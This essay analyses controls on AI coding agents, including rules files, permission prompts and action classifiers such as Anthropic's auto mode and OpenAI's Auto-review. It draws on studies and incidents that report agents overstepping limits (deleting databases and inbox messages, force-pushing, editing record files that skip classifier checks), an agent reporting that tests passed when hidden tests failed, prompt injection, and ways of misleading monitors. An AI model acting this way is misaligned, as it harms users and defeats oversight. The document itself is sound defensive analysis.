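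Guardrails can also give false assurance, because a manager who hears that an agent has them may stop supervising it. Rabanser and colleagues similarly worry that a company could use their scores to justify releasing an agent too early. But this objection assumes that people were supervising properly before. In a study that Anthropic published in August, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command that appeared partway through their work, so there was little vigilance for a guardrail to reduce. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands.

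### What a control is worth

Whether the cost is acceptable is partly a matter of arithmetic. A control pays for itself when

p × L × r > c

where p is the chance of harm in one task, L is the loss if the harm happens, r is the share of that loss the control prevents, and c is what the control costs per task.

Suppose an agent causes serious harm in 1 task out of 10,000, and each incident costs the company $50,000. Both figures are invented. The average loss is then $5 per task. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions and caught 83%, so we can use 0.83 for r, the share of harm that a control prevents. The company should then pay at most $4.15 per task for such a control ($5 × 0.83).

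The answer depends heavily on L, which can differ by a factor of thousands between one agent and another. Keeping p and r the same:

| What goes wrong | Loss (L) | Most the control is worth per task |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds the wrong $80 order | $80 | less than 1 cent |
| The agent refunds the espresso machine | $640 | about 5 cents |
| A small company cannot serve its customers for a day | $50,000 | $4.15 |
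| A larger company permanently loses its customer records | $5 million | $415 |

If a classifier cost 5 cents per task, it would break even when the potential loss was about $600. That would make it barely worthwhile for espresso machines and a waste of money for coffee grinders. A fixed limit of $100 costs almost nothing to run, so the shop should have one either way.

By comparison, r makes little difference. Because Anthropic's sample was small, the true share of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, which would put the $4.15 figure between $3.50 and $4.55. However, Anthropic counted actions, while the formula uses losses. If the few actions that get through are the expensive ones, the real r is lower.

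p matters as much as L and is harder to estimate. If the true chance of harm were 3 in 10,000, the company would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 10,000 tasks without seeing any harm. So a clean record of that length can't show whether a control is worth $4.15 or three times as much.

The cost c includes false alarms as well as the expense of running the control. Anthropic's classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless tool calls, so a task with 50 such calls would produce 0.2 false alarms on average. If the agent responds by trying another route, that might add a cent per task. Having an employee review each false alarm, at $5 of their time, adds an average of $1 per task, which is acceptable if L is $50,000 but far too much if L is $640.

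Finally, r depends on what the control replaces. Anthropic says its classifier is a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission prompts, but arguably worse for people who carefully review every action. For these reviewers r would be negative, so they should keep reviewing even if the classifier is free.

### Where the cost test fails

The formula gives the same $4.15 for a one-in-a-million chance of losing $5 million as it does for the original example. But a company worth $2 million could survive a $50,000 loss, while a $5 million loss would bankrupt it and leave its customers and creditors to bear $3 million. If its owners counted only what they could lose, they would set L at $2 million and spend no more than $1.66 per task, so they would protect other people less in the cases where the damage is greatest.

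Multiplying the result by the number of tasks can also mislead, because the total is right on average but doesn't show how the losses will be spread. Thousands of customers may use the same model, and a flaw in it can affect all of them at once. In July, hundreds of agents took part in the same attack.

Nobody has a good estimate of p for the very worst outcomes. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, includes one from 2024 arguing that probabilities of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. They seem right that multiplying a guess by an enormous loss gives a number with little meaning. But the same problem affects anyone who uses a tiny p to argue that a control is unnecessary.

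Engineers in some industries limit the probability of a catastrophe, whatever the average loss. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Their safety score multiplies the chance of a violation by its severity, much like p × L. Yet they keep it out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still score well on average. A developer can similarly remove an agent's ability to delete backups without first estimating how often it would try.

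The formula also doesn't account for who bears the loss. For the man who wanted a gym class, L was zero. We could add the other member's loss to L, and a regulator could force that by making someone compensate her. But if the class was worth $30 to him and $20 to her, the sum would favour cancelling her place. She would still have a legitimate complaint, because people accept some risks in return for a benefit, and she got no benefit and had no choice.

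### Before release or after it

Narayanan and Kapoor's May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues that acting before a harm has appeared needs a stronger justification than acting afterwards. Precaution can deprive many people of a useful tool to stop a few from misusing it, and the harm may never take the form anyone predicted. They would rather invest in resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They admit that the transition will not be smooth by default, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

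They object to government restrictions on what companies may release, which they fear would lead to licences and to limits on models that anyone can download. Such rules would probably also protect the largest companies, which can spread the cost of a licence over more customers. Most of this argument does not apply to a developer that puts its own agent in a sandbox, because it restricts only itself. The complaint about delay still applies, because customers go without the agent while the developer works on controls.

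The better objection to the fifth premise is that people learn more from use than from testing. For example, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 10,000. At a million tasks a day, the same failure would typically appear within half an hour. Some problems will only appear in use, but a developer can choose how many people are using the agent when they do. This favours a small release with logging and limits already in place. It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of adoption, in which systems are given more consequential work as they prove reliable.

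Adding controls late can lead to harm and disruption. Railway could have extended its deletion delay to software requests earlier, but it did so only after PocketOS's outage. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) points out that the monitors OpenAI says would have given early warning of the July attack were not running during the tests. Besides whatever harm the attack did to Hugging Face, it led OpenAI to lock away the research model, delay its most advanced training runs and tighten security across its research systems.

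These examples are a little unfair to the sceptics, because in hindsight it is easy to identify the one control that would have helped. Companies also build controls that never stop anything, and those don't appear in incident reports. The fifth premise is therefore most convincing for controls that are easy to add and useful against many kinds of failure, such as narrow credentials, a delay before deletion, and logs that someone reads. It is less convincing for controls that depend on knowing how a particular agent misbehaves. For example, Anthropic could not have collected the real examples it used for its classifier before anyone had used the agent.

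## Written instructions and human approval

The two oldest controls on agents are written instructions about what not to do and a requirement that a person approve an action before the agent takes it. Both take little effort, a sentence to write or a click to approve, and coding agents still commonly offer them.

### What a rules file does

Many teams keep a plain-text rules file in their repository, the folder that holds a project's code. The coding agent reads this file before it starts work. Claude Code's version is called CLAUDE.md. Much of the advice in these files is about style or testing, but developers also include security rules, such as "never run npm publish" (that command releases a software package to the public).

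In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Yan (2026) collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and checked whether Claude Code had a built-in control that could enforce each security rule in them. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had one, depending on how closely the control had to match the wording. Yan's search missed about a third of the security rules, so the true share could differ. A setting can block `npm publish`, but "never put customer secrets in logs" requires a judgement about what counts as a secret, so it depends on the model unless the team builds its own check. The two rules look alike in the file, and the developer isn't told which one the software could enforce.

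*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested what a rules file does when an agent reaches a limit. Dhuri published the hypotheses and analysis code the day before starting the experiment. Four coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model) worked on small programs with a 278-word rules file, a neutral file of about the same length, or no file. Dhuri scored the programs with tests that the agents could not read.

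Three of the agents also met four boundaries, and the rules file gained a sentence about each:

- a service that refused the agent's request, beside an older route marked "do not use"
- a destructive administrator command, beside a powerful access token that the task did not need
- an instruction planted in material the agent had to read
- a recommendation to install an invented software package

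At the first three, Dhuri placed a gate between the agent and a mock service. The gate was ordinary software that used a fixed list of forbidden requests and no model. Agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 gated steps, three times without the rules file and twice with it. OpenCode made all five attempts, and the gate blocked them all.

Dhuri had also meant to run these cases without the gate, but an error in the run script left it on whenever an agent had the rules file or no file. The study therefore cannot show whether the file changes what agents do when nothing stops them. The difference between three attempts and two is no evidence either way, because each condition had only 15 runs per boundary and Dhuri's plan required at least 20 for a verdict. Dhuri also switched off the agents' permission prompts to isolate the effect of the file, so the study didn't test what the prompts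 would have caught.

The file prohibited the agent from using credentials it had not been given. One result suggests this may have helped, though it comes from too few runs to rely on. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository. With the file, the token never reached the service, though the gate had to block one attempt.

The file's clearest effect was on Codex CLI, which scored 99.0% on the hidden tests when it had no rules file and only 67.7% when it had one. For each of the other agents, the difference was under 2.5 points. One line of the file required an "idempotency key" for any operation that might be repeated, such as a payment. The key is a unique code that lets a server recognise a repeated request and avoid charging someone twice. Another line required agents to implement exactly what each task asked. Codex required the key in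 parts of the programs where the task had not mentioned it, and the hidden tests failed because they never sent one. In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. The tests it had written did pass, but it had failed more than half of the hidden ones.

Codex's reading was defensible, because the file told agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Dhuri, who wrote both the file and the tests, had not noticed that the two lines could clash. Codex lost a third of its score on six small programs, each run once, so it may not lose as much elsewhere. Still, a team could not have predicted from the file that three agents would read the line one way and the fourth another.

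Written instructions can still strongly influence agents. Dhuri cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which agents tended to follow an outdated rules file even when it contradicted the project's code. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. Dhuri also cites ContextCov, a system that turns written rules into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with those checks and 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt.

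*When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) points out that the harness enforces some requests for approval, while others exist only because of written instructions such as "ask me first". *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A permission prompt, which is a request that a person approve one action before it runs, is more dependable because the harness waits for an answer, but the answer is only useful if the person has thought about it.

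### Approval fatigue

Before auto mode, Claude Code by default asked users to approve every file change and shell command. Anthropic describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. By contrast, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work.

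The 97% approval rate is weak evidence that users approve commands without reading them. Most commands are harmless, so a perfectly careful user would also approve nearly all of them. And people may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, without having spotted any danger. The comparison shows that users are willing to say no, but not how many of the approved commands they had read.

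Other figures suggest that many people no longer use the prompts to check what an agent does. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Code review can miss actions such as deleting a file or reading a password, which may leave no trace in the code.

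Warning people about the risks may not help much. In the same survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They needed this adjustment because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

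Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found somewhat better results, with 47.7% of surveyed practitioners saying they read permission requests carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time. Both surveys rely on self-reports, which probably overstate diligence. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to work faster.

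Careful reading also has limits, because many approval prompts don't contain the information a person needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and identifies user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without making its effects clear. For example, a request to run `setup.py` looks routine, but the script could do almost anything.

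### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired the 1,053 testers mentioned earlier through a research vendor, and they worked in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that it concerned permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command. Anthropic then checked which of the same commands auto mode's classifier would have blocked.

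The testers blocked 143 commands and the classifier blocked 937. Anthropic also reported how often only one of them caught the danger, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so they would have been a poor backup.

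Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. Some of the testers' decline may be a selection effect, since those who reached 50 prompts may have approved commands quickly from the start. Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because testers let through about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

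Anthropic was assessing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. It reports that business customers who adopt auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Its announcement did not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge whether they happened to suit the classifier. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a database was deleted, and they may have been in a hurry to finish. People probably take more care with their own systems, and 76.6% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But knowing about the evaluation may have made the testers more careful than usual.

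People did much better in two smaller experiments. Yan asked people outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping, in which some actions went beyond the assigned task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to judge requests from an office agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set.

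| Experiment | People approving each action | Bad requests | Share of bad requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per coding session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues (conventional prompt) | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |

The people and tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but people have more reason to stay alert when they see a bad request every two or three prompts than when they have just approved 40 harmless ones. Yan's prompts also described familiar things in plain language, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Real coding sessions are more like Anthropic's study in both respects, so 13.6% may be more accurate for them, but it is not a general measure of human vigilance.

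### Manual and automatic approval in real use

Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. It drew these from sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

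Flagged sessions are not a random sample, so this difference may not mean that auto mode more than halves serious harm. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and 24 in each caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions and 381 manual ones, including all the harmful ones, then harm would appear in 2.4% and 6.3% of the flagged sessions. The two modes would be equally safe, and the whole gap would come from how many harmless sessions the systems flagged. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

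Users also choose their mode. Someone working on a live database may keep the prompts on because a mistake would be serious, so manual sessions would contain more serious harm regardless of the prompts' effect. Alternatively, cautious people may prefer manual approval, which would make it look safer than it is.

The tester study is better evidence because people and the classifier faced the same commands. It gives good reason to think that prompting for every action offers little protection during long coding sessions. Willison wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, but he readily accepted this claim. It is still unclear how much harm auto mode prevents in ordinary use.

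### Approvals worth asking for

Users of commercial agents often have to choose between constant approval prompts and an automatic reviewer they have little control over, according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). Developers could also ask people for approval less often and give them more information to base their decisions on.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. A reviewer who would answer five prompts carefully may reflexively approve a malicious action near the end of 300. This model is plausible, but it isn't based on data from real reviewers, and Yan's experiment complicates it. Some participants set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. This cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who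 were asked about every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach that reached them, perhaps because they felt that their rules had already dealt with the danger. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't refute the model, but it shows that reducing the number of prompts doesn't automatically make reviewers more careful.

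It makes sense to save approval prompts for actions where a mistake could do serious damage. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The shop's $100 limit works similarly. An employee whose job is to check refunds is also in a better position to judge a request than a programmer whose work a prompt has just interrupted.

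The approver needs to see the consequence of the action. In one of the scenarios that Hossain and colleagues used, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the name is innocent, but the file contains the raw invoices. The researchers gave four groups of 20 people different amounts of help with requests like this:

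| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain, because the plausible range runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than with the log to about 4 more. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 85.8% with the fullest prompt compared with 91.7% with the short description. At 33 seconds each, 50 of the fullest prompts would take nearly half an hour, so they are only practical if there are few of them.

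In the shop, a staff member who sees only "Approve refund of $640?" has to look up the details. A better prompt would include the facts that the customer reported a broken $80 grinder and that this refund is for an espresso machine nobody has complained about.

Users can also approve a plan instead of each step, which some agents already allow, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The user makes one decision before anything has happened, and a plan describes the agent's intended actions better than a single command does. The 39% rejection rate suggests that many people engage with plans. But in *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), six of the 10 software practitioners interviewed described skimming, rushing or waving through plan reviews. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or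 expected to inspect the result later.

That is a reasonable habit for code, which a developer can reject after reading it, but it doesn't help with a payment or an email. Even for code, later inspection can give false confidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a controlled study of 36 people doing programming tasks with an agent, in which participants were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible error.

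Earlier research cited by Felder and colleagues found that agents also often depart from their plans. Approving a plan therefore protects the user only if something stops the agent when it departs from that plan. For example, if a staff member at the shop approved "refund the grinder and email the customer", the harness would have to hold any refund for a different order.

Experienced users seem to be moving away from approving steps altogether. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports Anthropic's finding that these users let the agent work alone for longer but interrupt it more often. Interrupting works well when an agent spends twenty minutes on the wrong approach, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which an agent deleted in nine seconds.

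## Classifiers that check each action

An action classifier can stop even a nine-second deletion, because the harness waits for the classifier's result before running the command. It could also catch the shop's mistaken refund for a $70 kettle, but only if its input showed that the customer had complained about a grinder and that the order being refunded was for a kettle.

### Judging text and judging actions

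Early classifiers for language models judged text. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is a small language model that sorts users' messages and chatbots' replies into categories of harmful content, such as violence. This suits a chatbot, which only produces text. But an agent can do harm with a tool call whose text is inoffensive, such as a $640 refund for the wrong order. Yang (2026), presenting a rival tool in *AgentTrust*, rightly points out that Llama Guard's verdict on a command to delete every file on a computer would depend on the surrounding text, not on the deletion being irreversible.

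Text classifiers can also raise false alarms when developers apply them to actions. *Parallax* (2026) describes an agent safety system with a classifier trained to recognise prompt injection in text. When the classifier checked every type of action, the system blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. In 14 of those cases, the classifier had labelled an ordinary step, such as writing a file or sending an email, as an injection, with the highest possible confidence. When the system sent those types of action to a language model that could consider the context, it blocked none of the 50.

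In 2025, Meta added LlamaFirewall, a free set of guardrails for agents, to its tools. It combined a scanner for injected instructions, a scanner for insecure code, and a model that read the agent's reasoning to check whether the agent was still working on the user's task. In 2026, makers of coding agents began building action classifiers into their products. Anthropic launched auto mode on March 24, and OpenAI released Auto-review, a similar feature for Codex, in April.

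An action classifier has to work out what a command would do in its setting and whether the user authorised it, and the command's wording may not be enough to determine either. For example, a routine upload of code to the team's private repository can look almost the same as a command that leaks the code to a public one.

### How auto mode sorts actions

Auto mode sends only some actions to its classifier. In Anthropic's March account, a proposed action goes through these steps:

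1. The harness allows tools that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with any actions that the user's own settings allow.
2. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. The first stage of the classifier gives a one-word answer, to block or not.
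4. If the first stage says to block, a second stage looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the second stage also decides to block, the agent receives the refusal as the tool's result and carries on.
6. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the harness stops the agent and turns to the user.

The allowlist in the first step saves time on low-risk actions, but users' own settings can undermine it. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule allowing any shell command. Another 43% had a rule allowing any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Auto mode therefore ignores such rules, though Anthropic says its list of overly broad rules is bound to be incomplete.

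Because edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, a coding agent can do its most common work without waiting for a check. Anthropic justifies this by saying that users can review these edits through version control, which records each change to the code. But the classifier cannot stop a harmful edit in that folder.

Splitting the classifier into two stages saves money because most actions are harmless and don't need the second stage's expensive reasoning. The first stage has instructions to err on the side of blocking. The second receives the same input with a different final instruction, so the model can reuse most of the computation from the first stage. However, the second stage never reviews actions that the first wrongly allows, and it can overturn correct blocks.

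Both stages follow a fixed set of instructions with more than 20 rules about what to block. The rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unfamiliar code or services, and skipping review or interfering with other people's work. The classifier checks each action against these rules, then against a short list of exceptions, and then against what the user asked for. It must judge each action by its effect, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier considers what the script does.

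### What the classifier does not receive

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose and the results of its tools.

It removes the prose because an agent could mislead the classifier, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. LlamaFirewall does the opposite and has a model read the agent's reasoning for signs of trouble. That model can be misled by the reasoning, but a classifier that sees only actions can't detect a harmful plan whose individual steps look innocent.

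Anthropic removes the tool results because prompt injections usually arrive through them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a web address. If the agent follows it, the classifier receives the tool call that would send the passwords, but not the file, and can detect that the user didn't ask for this.

Anthropic tested two alternatives. Including the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because the transcript became longer and harder to read. Given only the tool calls, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

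Hiding the results can make the classifier miss the agent's mistakes, as in the example of the shop's kettle. The agent proposes a $70 refund for a numbered order. The customer's message mentions a grinder but no order number, and the list of her orders came back as a tool result. A classifier built like auto mode's would not have that list, which shows that the number belonged to a kettle, so it would probably miss the mistake. Anthropic accepts this kind of gap in return for protection against injection.

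Anthropic has since narrowed the gap a little by having the harness look up certain facts. According to its current documentation, *permission modes*, the harness checks for unsaved work in a code project before a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. The harness also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private. These facts come from software that Anthropic controls, so passing them on carries less risk than passing on whatever text a tool returned.

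A separate scanner checks tool results for prompt injection before the agent reads them. It passes suspicious-looking content on with a warning, so a false alarm does little harm, but the warning helps only if the agent heeds it. An attacker would need to get past the scanner, divert the agent, and have it propose an action that the classifier accepts, even though the attacker's text is not part of the classifier's input. The 720 failed injection attempts mentioned earlier tested these defences together.

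Agents that delegate work need extra checks. When one agent gives a task to another, the second agent receives the task as if a user had written it, so everything in it looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the first agent hands it over, while the real user's request is still available for comparison. When the second agent finishes, the classifier checks its actions again in case something the agent read diverted it.

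### After a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets an instruction to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. This makes false positives tolerable in long tasks, because each one usually leads to a retry instead of ending the session. However, an agent with many retries may eventually propose a harmful action that the classifier allows. The limits of three refusals in a row and 20 in total are meant to prevent this.

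In March, the harness ended an unattended run when the agent reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the harness now refuses the action but lets the agent keep working. This prevents a few false positives from ending an overnight job, but it also means that reaching a limit no longer stops a run that nobody is watching.

Users can overrule some of the classifier's refusals. But since August, Anthropic has designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. Users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

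### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested each stage on three sets of actions: ordinary tool calls by its employees' agents, real overeager actions, and artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary calls blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Artificial leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

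The second stage cut false alarms by about 95%, from 850 to 40. It also let through about five of the roughly 49 overeager actions that the first stage had caught.

The overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these 52 actions to tune the first stage, so the 6.6% is probably better than it would be on new actions. The artificial leaks were easier to catch, perhaps because users rarely ask an agent to send secrets to strangers. Deleting a branch is harder to judge because users often want it.

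### Mistakes about consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly labelled the action as one the user had agreed to.

For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to the code). The agent decides to force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history and can erase a colleague's work. The classifier identifies the force-push as dangerous but treats the request to clean up as permission. In other cases, the classifier treated a user's single earlier approval of something similar as a general policy.

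Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. This is not very surprising, because people often give permission in vague terms and expect others to understand how far it goes. A classifier that requires explicit permission for everything will block a lot of work that the user wanted. Extra reasoning may not help much either, since it also gives the model more chances to produce an excuse for the action.

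According to the current documentation, a user can lift a block only by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" is not enough without the name of the branch. An approval normally covers one action.

Restrictions are easier to impose. If the user says "don't push", the classifier should block uploads until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent concludes that it no longer applies. The classifier rereads the conversation at each check to find the restriction, which the harness doesn't store as a rule. The restriction can therefore be lost if the harness condenses a long history. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

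### A million checked actions

Suppose a company's agents propose 1,000,000 actions that go to the classifier, and 100 of them are dangerous. The company's numbers are invented, but we can apply Anthropic's March rates to them:

- dangerous actions blocked = 100 × 83% = 83
- dangerous actions missed = 100 × 17% = 17
- harmless actions blocked = 999,900 × 0.4% ≈ 4,000

Only about one block in 49 stops a dangerous action. If the security team investigated every block, it would probably soon pay as little attention to them as people do to permission prompts. The proportion is this low because dangerous actions are rare. If 1,000 of the million actions were dangerous, about one block in six would be correct.

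This is a good reason to send refusals to the agent first, since the agent doesn't get bored.

In the same example, the first stage alone would block about 93 of the dangerous actions, ten more than both stages together, but it would also block about 85,000 harmless ones. With a limit of 20 refusals per session, it would call the user back after about 235 harmless actions on average. Adding the second stage raises that to 5,000.

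Whether the second stage is worth using depends on how much an interruption costs. It prevents about 81,000 false alarms and lets through about ten more dangerous actions, or roughly 7,800 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. If a false alarm costs one cent, avoiding that many saves $78. If every twentieth one also takes $5 of someone's time, the saving is about $2,000. Both amounts are much less than the $50,000 loss in the earlier example, so a company whose agents can reach important data could reasonably choose the first stage alone, though its staff might respond to the interruptions by switching the checks off.

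### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex can work freely inside its sandbox. An action goes to review only if it needs to cross the sandbox's boundary or requires approval for some other reason. *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for this feature, stresses that the feature changes who reviews a request and gives the agent no new permissions.

The reviewer is a second Codex agent with the single job of deciding whether the action should run. The two designs differ in several ways:

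| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip review | Read-only actions, project edits, and actions the user's narrower rules allow | Actions already allowed inside the sandbox |
| What the reviewer receives | User's messages and tool calls | User's messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and tool results |
| Looking things up | The harness supplies certain facts | The reviewer can run read-only checks, but rarely does |
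| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in total | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| At the limit | The user takes over approval, if present | The harness ends the agent's current turn |

Auto-review would be more likely to judge the kettle case correctly, because its reviewer could read the list of orders. But that reviewer is also exposed to injected text in tool results and to persuasion in the agent's messages. Neither reviewer receives the agent's private reasoning.

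*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates auto-review with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval, but went to the reviewer instead, which refused seven. In four of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in the other three it stopped and asked the user.

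The sandbox removes about 93% of the actions from review, but this means the reviewer does not check for harm that an agent can do inside the sandbox, such as ruining the project's own files. Auto mode leaves a similar gap for project edits.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial overeager actions, a false-negative rate of 9.7%. This is lower than Anthropic's 17%, but Anthropic used real actions, so the figures do not show which product is safer. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved, which suggests it rarely blocks actions that people would allow. This is weaker evidence of safety, since people approve nearly everything.

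Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not guarantee security or defend against a scheming model. A model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox. They also report that testers were able to mislead the reviewer in some cases.

### Ambiguous requests

The first independent test of auto mode gave much worse results than Anthropic's own test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for an agent to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or remove old branches. The requests vary in how explicit they are, how many things they might cover, and whether a mistake would affect a test system or a live one. An answer key lists what the agent may act on in each case.

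The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the answer key allowed, and auto mode let 115 (81%) of those through. It also blocked 20% of the permitted actions.

Part of the problem was that many actions never reached the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it sometimes edited the file where the simulated system kept its records. The file was in the project folder, so auto mode allowed the edit without a check. These edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. The classifier also missed 64 of the 91 actions (70%) that it checked and should have blocked, so the unchecked edits raised the overall miss rate by only about 11 percentage points. It also blocked 32% of the permitted actions it checked.

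Auto mode made little difference to the final outcome. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

As Ji and colleagues note, these results do not contradict Anthropic's 17%. They put permitted and forbidden targets side by side in almost every task, while Anthropic collected mistakes from ordinary work. Anthropic also warned at launch that risky actions might get through when intent is ambiguous, and it offered auto mode mainly as a replacement for having no checks. AmPermBench shows how large the problem can be when intent is ambiguous.

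The finding about file edits is harder to dismiss as out of scope. Version control is a reasonable safeguard for source code, which usually does nothing until someone runs it, but a change to a file that controls a live system may do damage before anyone reviews it. The test used simulated systems, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real projects. Anthropic still allows most project edits without a check, though the classifier now checks edits to a list of protected files.

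### Rules that nobody had stated

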